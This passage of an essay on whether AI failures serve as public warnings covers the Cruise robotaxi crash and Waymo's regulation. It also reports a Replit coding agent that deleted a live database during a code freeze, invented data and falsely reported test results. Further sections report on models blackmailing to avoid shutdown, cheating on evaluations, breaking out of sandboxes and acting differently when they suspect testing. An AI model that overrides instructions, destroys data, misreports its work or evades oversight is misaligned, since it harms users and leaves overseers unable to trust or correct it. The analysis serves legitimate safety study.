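Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. On 2 November it recalled all 950 copies of the driverless system, with a software update that would have kept the car still. Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

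The fines were small by comparison, about $2.1 million in total. The CPUC collected $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight, and the criminal case added $500,000. All of these fines were for what Cruise had failed to report, and no agency fined the company for the dragging.

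In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis (GM, 2024). It had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. In its statement, GM blamed the time and money that expansion would take and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not mention the crash. These reasons are hard to separate from the crash, which had taken Cruise's driverless taxis off the road while its main competitor kept growing.

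### How regulators treated Waymo

That competitor was Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in five cities. Waymo said that its cars had one-fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, and one-twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians.

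Yet the same Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses, which is illegal in every state. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 cases between the start of the school year and 1 December 2025, including some after a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. In one, a student was still in the road. As with an agent that handles most refunds well but always fails on foreign currencies, people can keep the cars away from the task they do badly. The district tried to do this by asking Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, and the district could not make it comply.

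Federal regulators moved more slowly than California had with Cruise. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. Eleven months later, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had come after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA also investigated a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked hard, and the child had minor injuries.

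In June 2026 Waymo recalled cars because a software defect let them enter closed roadworks, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). California again went further on 17 November, when its DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo linked the order to its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

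Waymo's good overall record therefore did not exempt it from regulation, though it may have helped the company keep most of its business. The school bus cases are also a partial exception to the expectation that failures that hurt nobody lead only to jokes and a patch. No collisions occurred, and Waymo did issue a patch, but a federal agency then checked whether it had worked.

### General rules or one operator fewer?

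On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney asked the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion for all driverless taxis, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). But Waymo kept expanding, and the immediate effect of the crash was to remove one operator.

The California DMV later issued general rules under a 2024 state law. Since 1 July 2026, these have allowed police to send a company a notice when its car breaks traffic law. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and be able to clear their cars from an emergency area within two minutes of being told to. Jacobs writes in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the DMV can now limit where a fleet drives and how fast, and that companies face stricter testing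 before they get a permit.

The Cruise crash happened before the legislature passed the law and may have contributed to it, as may the fire department's long-standing complaints. Most of the new duties deal with traffic violations and blocked emergency crews, which fits the complaints better than it fits the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) illustrates the need for the rules with Waymo incidents, including an illegal U-turn for which police could not write a ticket because there was no driver. But these incidents happened after the law passed, so they can't have led to it. The regulations also opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks, and the industry's trade association praised them.

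Waymo's success probably weakened the case for stricter rules. Because Waymo was driving the same streets and hurting few people, officials could blame the crash on Cruise without tightening the rules for all driverless cars. If Cruise had been the only operator, its suspension would have ended driverless taxis in the city, and California would have had to decide on what terms to let them back.

But this is also how licensing is supposed to work. The DMV withdrew permission from a company it could not trust and let another continue, and when Waymo developed a problem on freeways, the DMV closed the freeways to Waymo. If Waymo's injury figures are right, a total ban after the Cruise crash would have left more people hurt. Better engineering, such as Cruise's own update, would have spared the victim the dragging, and the public would have lost a warning that led to only modest rules.

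### Where software agents differ

The United States has no comparable licensing body for AI agents, so no official could suspend an agent's permit while its developer explained what went wrong. Even if Congress created one, an agent that manages databases or negotiates contracts would have no yardstick as obvious as those for robotaxis. Exponent could ask what an attentive driver would have done, and regulators can compare injuries per mile.

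A street crash also has witnesses, and the authorities who respond to it talk to one another, whereas the victim of an AI agent's error may not notice it for months. Cars are easier to recall, too. Cruise and GM owned all 950 systems and could park them, but a developer cannot recall copies of an AI model that anyone can download.

The crash was also poor evidence about loss of control, because it gave no reason to fear that a more capable robotaxi would escape its operators. A more capable one would have recognised the woman and stayed where it was, so the natural lesson was to build better robotaxis.

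## The Replit database deletion of 2025

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database after its user, the American entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent belonged to Replit, a California company whose customers describe the software they want in ordinary English and have an AI write it, a practice called vibe coding. The deletion injured nobody, but Lemkin posted about the project daily, so the public could follow an agent disobeying its user almost as it happened.

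### Nine days with the agent

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies, and he wanted an app built around a database of business contacts. He loved the work at first, calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). In three and a half days he ran up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan.

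Lemkin then found that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported the result of a software test. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. SFist (2025) quotes one of his instructions as "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to SaaStr's own account, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. The Register reports the same number from a video in which he also complained about 4,000 fictional people the agent had created, so it is not certain which order he repeated eleven times.

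On 18 July Lemkin posted that the database was gone. The agent had responded to empty query results by running destructive commands on live data, which wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It could do this because Replit used one database for preview, testing and live operation, as Heise's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Lemkin had assumed that they used separate databases.

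When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it confessed. Fortune (2025) quotes it as calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and writing that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been working with it for nine days. It also wrote that it had panicked. These statements are not good evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model can write a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason played any part in it. Lemkin's questions also contained much of the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. He had earlier made it write an apology for other errors, and found half-truths in that too.

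The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version because it had destroyed them all. He tried anyway, and the restore worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which plausibly explains this particular falsehood. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide described the restore function, so Lemkin could have looked it up.

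Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, credits Replit. Heise reports a lasting loss of around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr reports that Lemkin had put in 100 hours in total before the deletion, so the real loss may have been smaller.

The deletion was a mistake, since it did nothing to advance the app, and it was unauthorised, since Lemkin had forbidden it. But the agent did not have to get past any barrier. The freeze existed only as instructions in a conversation, and Replit's software still gave the agent full access to the database.

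### A refund and a patch

On 20 July Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He also announced separate databases for development and live use, better restore tools, and a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Replit delivered the main items. Its blog, which PulseAugur reposts, announced the planning mode. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app, though customers with some older databases have to turn it on themselves.

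These changes protect the data but don't make the agent follow instructions. On 20 July Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit, and seconds later the agent broke one again. SaaStr thought the planning mode would let customers talk to the agent safely but still wouldn't enforce a freeze.

There is no sign that any regulator opened a case over the deletion, or that any legislator proposed a bill because of it. Replit, unlike Cruise, had no permit that an official could suspend. The European Union was preparing guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents, but *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes them as covering high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure. The deleted database, a list of business contacts, is unlikely to count as such a setting.

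Researchers paid more attention to the incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists among its harms an AI that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which is probably a garbled reference to this case. In March 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was collecting advice on agent security. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, told the center that agents can be a threat without any attacker or misaligned goal, and gave deleted production databases as an example of a catastrophic failure. The government's request covered agent security in general, including attacks and hidden backdoors, so it is weak evidence that officials were reacting to Replit.

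### Other agents, other databases

Other deployed agents have made similar mistakes. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator reportedly made a $31.43 purchase without authorisation, despite a safety protocol, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The software engineer Vanlightly recounts that, days after the Replit deletion, an agent built on Google's Gemini deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

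Cases in 2026 were more serious. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly deleted a production system at DataTalks.Club, an online community, according to another entry in the AI Incident Database. In April the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, misread a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), Cursor deleted the live database and its backups. PocketOS was down for 30 hours and lost a significant amount of data. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures by agents that work for people, cites the case.

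The PocketOS incident is discouraging for anyone who expects an industry to learn from failures. Nine months earlier, Replit and its unhappy customer had publicly agreed that an agent should not have unrestricted access to live data. Replit changed its product, but that did not protect people who used another company's agent, and no rule required other companies to do the same.

### Counting the failures

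By October 2026, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, ITWeb reports, including deletions of files and databases, financial transactions, break-ins and interference with shutdown controls. ITWeb also reports that OpenAI alone had disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms, so the database's total depends heavily on what its editors treat as one incident.

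Other lists are larger. The security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records, but 285 of these are laboratory demonstrations or responsibly reported security flaws, and only five of those 285 involved real harm. The records most like the Replit case are the 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which had real consequences for somebody.

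People seldom publish accounts of harmless failures, so these rarely reach a registry. The share of all agent failures that do harm may therefore be lower than the recorded 95 per cent. Kumar and colleagues warn that their records can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without trouble.

All these lists also miss incidents that companies do not disclose. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, says in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that developers and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them undisclosed. Some were ordinary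 internal tests, so that figure, like the Vienna database's 30, is not a reliable count of harm.

### Who pays for a failure

Lemkin was the first to lose time and money. He had chosen to use an experimental tool, but he probably did not understand the risk. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its product to people who could not program, who are the least likely to ask whether test and live data share a database.

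Some people harmed by AI agents had no choice about their use. The AI Incident Database lists the end users of SaaStr's database among those the deletion harmed, along with Lemkin and his company. The harm to them was probably slight, since the data was recovered. PocketOS's customers were worse off, because they depended on its software to run their own businesses and many may not have known that an agent had access to it.

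Compensation seldom reaches that far. A refund from Replit returns what Lemkin paid but doesn't make up for the hours he spent, and the people in his database get nothing. Courts may help some victims. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, and Rabanser and colleagues read the ruling as making organisations answerable for their agents' outputs. A customer of a firm like PocketOS could use that reasoning against the firm, which would then have to recover the money from whoever supplied the agent. Few people would bother to bring a claim over an afternoon's lost business.

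Some victims never learn that an agent was involved. Lemkin had an audience and enjoyed telling the story, but a small company that loses its customers' records to an agent has good reasons to restore the backup and say nothing, since publicity would drive away more customers.

### Causing, allowing and learning from failures

Elmore refuses to hope for warning shots because of this harm. She says she will never wish for the disasters she is trying to prevent, and that dwelling on any benefits distracts campaigners from preventing them. Some who sympathise with her suggest hoping for a policy window instead, whatever opens it. That avoids wishing for harm, but it leaves open whether to prevent a failure that you suspect would be instructive.

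Suppose a Replit engineer had noticed in June 2025 that test and live data shared one database, and had then made the agent wipe a customer's records to alarm the public. That would have been sabotage, which people who hope for warning shots are not asking for.

It would hardly have been better if the engineer had instead left the flaw alone because an accident would teach people something. Customers were relying on Replit's engineers to fix such flaws, and Lemkin would have lost the same data.

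A university researcher deciding whether to work on reliability has no special duty to Replit's customers, and anyone who picks one project leaves others undone. It is reasonable to choose another project because it is more important, but harder to defend choosing it because agent failures are useful, since that plan works only if strangers who were never asked get hurt. A large and likely benefit might justify even that. But the clearest benefit of the Replit deletion was a separate database for Replit's customers, which the company could have provided without an accident.

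Elmore doesn't object to learning from failures that have already happened, and she wants campaigners to make good use of any disaster that does occur. Some of her critics say that accidents matter mainly to engineers. They point out that governments already want aircraft to be safe, and that a crash investigation adds the details of a real failure nobody had thought to test for.

Reports of agent failures often lack that detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that incident reports rely mostly on public information, which leaves out the agent's written reasoning and browsing history. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures in Manifold's collection fully explained the root cause.

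### What people learn from a deleted database

An analyst in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* called the deletion "a stark warning", which is almost the language of AI safety, but he was warning about the risk of bringing agents into software development. Another analyst recommended the controls that professional developers already use. SaaStr recommended similar measures, with separate environments, tight permissions, logs of every action, and backups that a person has checked without relying on the AI. Vanlightly advised planning for the clean-up.

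Others concluded that AI was not capable enough for the job. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that generative AI "isn't a reliable programming partner". The Fast Company article said the episode was not a catastrophic software failure. It warned that vibe coders might misunderstand what their tools can do, a warning that puts part of the blame on the user.

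Each of these conclusions is reasonable, but none is that AI could become too capable to control. Believing that AI is incompetent may even make people less afraid of that. Someone who has watched an agent delete the data it was supposed to organise, and then give wrong information about restoring it, may find it hard to imagine a later system outwitting its developers.

Lemkin is a partial exception. After the weekend he said that AI safety felt "more visceral" to him and that he was "a little worried about safety now", but he did not call for anyone to slow down. He went back to using Replit the day after he reported the deletion, and told Fortune that vibe coding would eventually be good enough.

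The deletion matters even if the agent was only a clumsy tool. A user gave it a clear order and repeated it, but the agent still disobeyed. Developers and customers rely on written orders to control much of what agents do, and this one failed, whether the agent was confused or had some aim of its own. An agent with the same weakness and access to a bank's systems would be dangerous even if it meant no harm. Replit's new databases limit what a disobedient agent can destroy, but agents could continue to disobey without the public seeing the effects.

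This incident does little to show that people could lose control of AI. Unlike the imaginary shopping agent that charged groceries to an employer's account, Replit's agent got no closer to finishing its task by breaking the rule. The invented data and the false test report from earlier in the week might have helped it, since they made a faulty app look as if it worked. That resembles reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Nobody has shown that the agent was reward hacking, and it may simply have been making things up. But Masad's explanation for the false claim about restoring the data, missing documentation, would not account for a false test result.

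## Would more reliable agents give fewer warnings?

People who fear that reliability research removes warnings assume that agents are becoming more reliable and that the public hears about fewer failures as a result. Agents have become more reliable in some ways and hardly at all in others. Whether the public hears about fewer failures depends mostly on what people do with the more reliable agents.

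### Fifteen models, five attempts each

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton University researchers who split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, also measured it in agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent worked through two standard sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that an assistant must answer by browsing the web, opening files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

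Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, gave tools a one-in-five chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the record of each run for broken rules. The researchers used the results to calculate twelve metrics: four for consistency, three each for robustness and predictability, and two for safety.

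Outcome consistency is the easiest of these to misread, because an agent that fails every time scores as high as one that succeeds every time. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's score on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five attempts make p = 0.8 and give a score of 0.6², or 0.36. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

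An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time can score 0.36, while another with the same success rate would score 1 if it always failed on foreign currencies and never on anything else.

An earlier version of the formula was even harsher, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website. It gave 0 to every task on which the five attempts disagreed, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Several readers noticed the problem, and the researchers corrected it. The corrected scores for the 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87.

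The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity)

P(violation) is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule. E(severity) is the average severity of those violations, counting 0.25 for a low one, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on four tasks in a hundred scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is 0.99. An agent that wipes a customer's records on one task in a hundred also scores 0.99. Only the second is likely to be reported in the press, so the safety score is a poor guide to how many warnings an agent will produce. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other qualities would hide rare disasters.

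### What two years of progress changed

Accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right, ranges from 17 to 80 per cent across the agents on Princeton's tracker, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These scales are not directly comparable, since a weak agent earns reliability points for failing consistently. But the researchers found the same pattern over time, with accuracy rising steadily over 24 months and reliability rising a little.

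Some parts of reliability did improve. Newer agents' stated confidence is closer to their real success rate. They also break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds are still their most common violation. Most agents, old and new, coped well when a tool failed.

Outcome consistency hardly improved. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because large models have more ways of tackling a task and so vary more between attempts. Agents also made little progress at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and on GAIA some of the newest did worse at this than their predecessors. Such an agent may correctly estimate that it is right about 80 per cent of the time but be unable to pick out the answers a person should check.

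The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on GAIA, where the work is more open-ended. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones, so the slow trend may not have lasted. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years. They did not expect this to happen, because they thought going from 90 to 99 per cent would be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. They also thought that, for agents doing high-stakes work alone, how they failed would matter until they were right 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time.

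If the study is right, people who want agents to fail in public don't need to act yet. The study also suggests a less harmful source of warnings. It argues that its tests could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release, for example by checking whether an order to leave the database alone still worked when phrased differently. The right test is easier to identify after an accident than before one. But engineers can learn much of what they learned from the deletion of Lemkin's database from a failed test of this kind, without anyone losing data, though a failed test is much less likely to impress a legislator.

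### A rough count of visible failures

Suppose reliability research succeeds anyway. The number of failures the public hears about still depends on several other things:

visible harmful failures = tasks × failure rate × share not caught × share made public

The failures counted here would do harm if nobody stopped them. The share not caught is the fraction of them that gets past human reviewers and automatic checks.

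As a hypothetical example, suppose people give agents a million tasks a year and the agents fail at 2 per cent of them, or 20,000. Engineers then cut the failure rate tenfold, to 0.2 per cent. If use stays the same, failures fall to 2,000. But companies that would not trust an agent that fails once in 50 tasks may well trust one that fails once in 500. If use grows twentyfold, agents attempt 20 million tasks and fail at 40,000, twice as many as before. More reliable agents reduce the number of failures only if use grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls.

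The answer also depends on human review. A programmer who reads each suggestion before accepting it will stop many bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues say this is how coding assistants became popular while they were still unreliable. As agents improve, reviewers find problems less often, from about once in 50 checks at a 2 per cent failure rate to about once in 500 at 0.2 per cent. Many owners will decide, some of them correctly, that the reviewer's time is more useful elsewhere.

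| Scenario | Tasks | Failure rate | Not caught | Made public | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 1 million | 2% | 10% | 1% | 20 |
| More reliable, same use | 1 million | 0.2% | 10% | 1% | 2 |
| More reliable, twentyfold use | 20 million | 0.2% | 10% | 1% | 40 |
| Twentyfold use and less review | 20 million | 0.2% | 50% | 1% | 200 |
| The same, after the press loses interest | 20 million | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 20 |

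The first and last rows have the same number of news stories, but the number of harmful failures that get past the checks rises from 2,000 in the first to 20,000 in the last. Someone who judged the danger by the news would miss this tenfold increase.

Only the second row supports the worry that more reliable agents would give fewer warnings. In that row, agents improve but people use and check them as much as before. That could happen where a law fixes how many agents may operate, or where a person must approve every decision. Otherwise, use would probably grow as agents improved, because companies are trying to sell them.

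Different kinds of reliability research also affect different parts of the formula. Rabanser and colleagues describe accuracy as a matter of how often agents fail and reliability as a matter of how they fail. An agent that flagged its doubtful answers might fail as often as before, but reviewers would know where to look and catch more of the failures. Tighter permissions might also leave the failure rate unchanged while reducing the damage from each failure.

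A weakness of the formula is that it treats failures as independent. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same model, and a flaw in that model can affect all of them in the same week. The public would react very differently to one large cluster of failures than to small failures spread over a year, even if the yearly total were the same.

### Rarer but worse

The table also leaves out how much harm each failure does. If the failure rate for a million tasks a year again falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent while the share not caught rises from 10 to 50 per cent, harmful failures fall from 2,000 to 1,000. But if owners let the better agents run the payroll instead of drafting emails, the average harmful failure might cost $1,000 instead of $100. Total damage would then rise from $200,000 to $1 million.

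Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos took the kinds of overeager or mistaken actions seen in earlier models less often than any of those models did. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, accepted this but still told users to stay careful. He expected a more capable model to get more important work and less supervision, and to go wrong in new ways. Anthropic has likewise said that the same model can be both its best behaved so far and the one whose misbehaviour is most dangerous.

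A very low rate can also mean many incidents. In its assessment of a later version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the remaining unauthorised actions at fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions (single model responses) it monitored. It judged that these actions were attempts to finish the user's task and served no separate goal. At just under that rate, a billion completions would still include almost 100,000 such actions.

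Fewer but more serious failures might well attract more attention. California's regulators tolerated dozens of incidents in which fire crews were blocked, then acted within weeks of one serious injury. But the case for letting agents fail in public was that they would fail while the stakes were low. If reliability research removes the minor failures first, and people respond by giving agents more important work, the remaining warnings will come from serious failures. Each will do more harm to its victims, and engineers will have had fewer small accidents to learn from beforehand.

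This is the best version of the hidden-cost argument, but it depends on owners loosening their safeguards after the agents improve. An owner who keeps the reviewer and the tight permissions gets fewer failures without getting more serious ones. So the argument supports keeping those safeguards at least as much as it supports leaving agents unreliable.

### Which failures disappear?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes may still take unauthorised actions. For example, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 to look for the answers to a test, the cause was not a lack of skill.

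The Princeton scores do not cover an agent's goals, and a small example shows why that matters. While checking their setup, the researchers found many cases where an agent answering GAIA questions went straight to a website that hosted the answers. An agent that always did this would look accurate and perfectly consistent. The researchers blocked the common copies of the answers and closed another route to them.

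Britain's AI Security Institute tested for this behaviour by giving five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity exercises with clear limits. It ran each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five went outside the limits, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. These are minimum figures, because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

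More capable models cheated neither more nor less often than weaker ones. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports the institute's view that the behaviour depends more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's ability. The institute also found that asking the models afterwards was a poor check, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

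This suggests that unauthorised actions will not disappear just because agents get better at their jobs. Developers would have to train against them specifically, which they can do up to a point. Newer models broke the rules in the Princeton airline tasks less often, and those rules include a ban on changing a booking without the customer's consent. Whether such training makes the public safer or only removes the evidence depends on how developers do it.

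### Training away the sign

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional firms, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the aim was to have something "visceral enough to land with people" and to describe it to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The test was therefore a deliberate attempt to produce a warning without blackmailing a real person.

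Anthropic then had to stop its own models from doing it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried training on scenarios like the ones in the test. They generated tens of thousands, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined. The average rate of misconduct across three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell from 22 per cent to 15.

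When the example answers also gave ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell sharply to about 3 per cent, and with more examples to about 1 per cent. Anyone who looked only at these tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

But training on cases so close to the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. Anthropic had used it on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did not get this training.

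The method that worked best looked much less like the test. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude answers thoughtfully. About 3 million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of one) improved test scores as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases, and the model also did better in the wider audits. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

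These results support part of the hidden-cost argument. A developer embarrassed by a public failure can train the next model on close copies of that failure, and the model will pass any test that resembles it. The public and the developer both lose a warning sign, while most of the underlying problem remains. This fits well with Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that developers suppress bad behaviour without understanding it.

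Researchers compared several explanations for Claude 4's blackmail and concluded that nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, which prepared it poorly for work with tools. Training that addressed this gap also reduced misconduct in situations it did not cover. If this kind of training eliminates a failure, it removes some of the danger along with the warning.

Outsiders cannot tell the two apart just by reading a developer's announcement that it has fixed a problem. They need results from tests that the developer did not train on, preferably ones that look nothing like the original failure. Even those tests cover a limited range of situations. Most of the experiments used older or smaller models in invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking.

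### Fewer break-outs and more suspicion

The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are harder to interpret. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent's actions, and tested the model inside it. The agent could complete most of the more than 1,800 test scenarios only by getting out of the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

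Unauthorised actions fell sharply, although we might have expected ordinary reliability work not to reduce this kind of failure. A model that stays within its authorisation has to leave most of these tasks unfinished, so greater skill at the tasks cannot explain the low figure.

But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, then 3.1 per cent is too low an estimate of the rate in real use. The test cannot show whether this happened. Anthropic still rated the risk of dangerous behaviour as low, relying also on its monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testers and research into the model's inner workings.

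In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating but was less comfortable with how Anthropic reaches it. Anthropic starts from its argument for the previous model and asks whether anything has changed enough to overturn it. He fears that Anthropic could keep dismissing the small changes in each new model after the original argument has stopped being true.

Users and regulators would want to know which explanation is right. If Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to break out, the missing warnings matter little, because there is less to warn about. If it has become better at recognising tests, laboratories will see fewer signs of trouble, and the first clear one may come from an agent already working in a company. British government researchers have reason to worry about the second possibility. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues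 (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Getting the warning from a weaker model

The warnings described so far all came from failures, but competence can alarm people too, as ChatGPT's skill at conversation alarmed Elmore. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues for better agents partly for this reason.

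What an agent can do depends on its underlying model and on the software around it, which breaks a task into steps, supplies tools and passes results along. With better software, a weaker model can reach the same level of ability. Suppose that legislators will take AI seriously once an agent can do an accountant's job for a week without help. With poor software, that might take a model powerful enough to deceive its overseers, whereas better software would let a weaker model do it, and legislators would react while the model was still easier to control.

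Christiano had other reasons to prefer this route. People can see what an agent is doing and intervene when it works in steps they can read. He thought deception was less likely when developers relied on such steps than when they trained one large system end to end. He also expected governments to respond mainly to what AI systems could do, unless there was a major warning shot such as an AI taking over a data centre.

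Christiano also argued that improving agents early would leave fewer cheap improvements for somebody to make later, all at once, when the models were more dangerous. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models but, he thought, perhaps only millions on making agents out of them, which left many such improvements unmade. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, they would slow it by half a day later, and he considered anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable.

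Losing a day now to gain half a day later can be worthwhile if later days are worth more. Christiano thought they were, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study and governments would be paying attention. He guessed that for technical safety work, a day with very powerful AI was worth about two present days, and often much more. At exactly two, the half-day gained is worth the present day lost, so the trade breaks even. If a later day is worth four present days, the trade gains the equivalent of one present day. If no time is gained later, the whole day is lost, whatever later days are worth.

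These are guesses, as Christiano recognized. He said he was ambivalent about the overall effect of better agents and only tentatively thought it was positive. Better agents would attract more investment in AI of every kind and leave less time to prepare. He strongly discouraged people from speeding up agent development to improve safety, partly because commercial developers were already looking for the same improvements. He mainly concluded that people should publish what they learn about agents' abilities, even if that helps someone build better agents.

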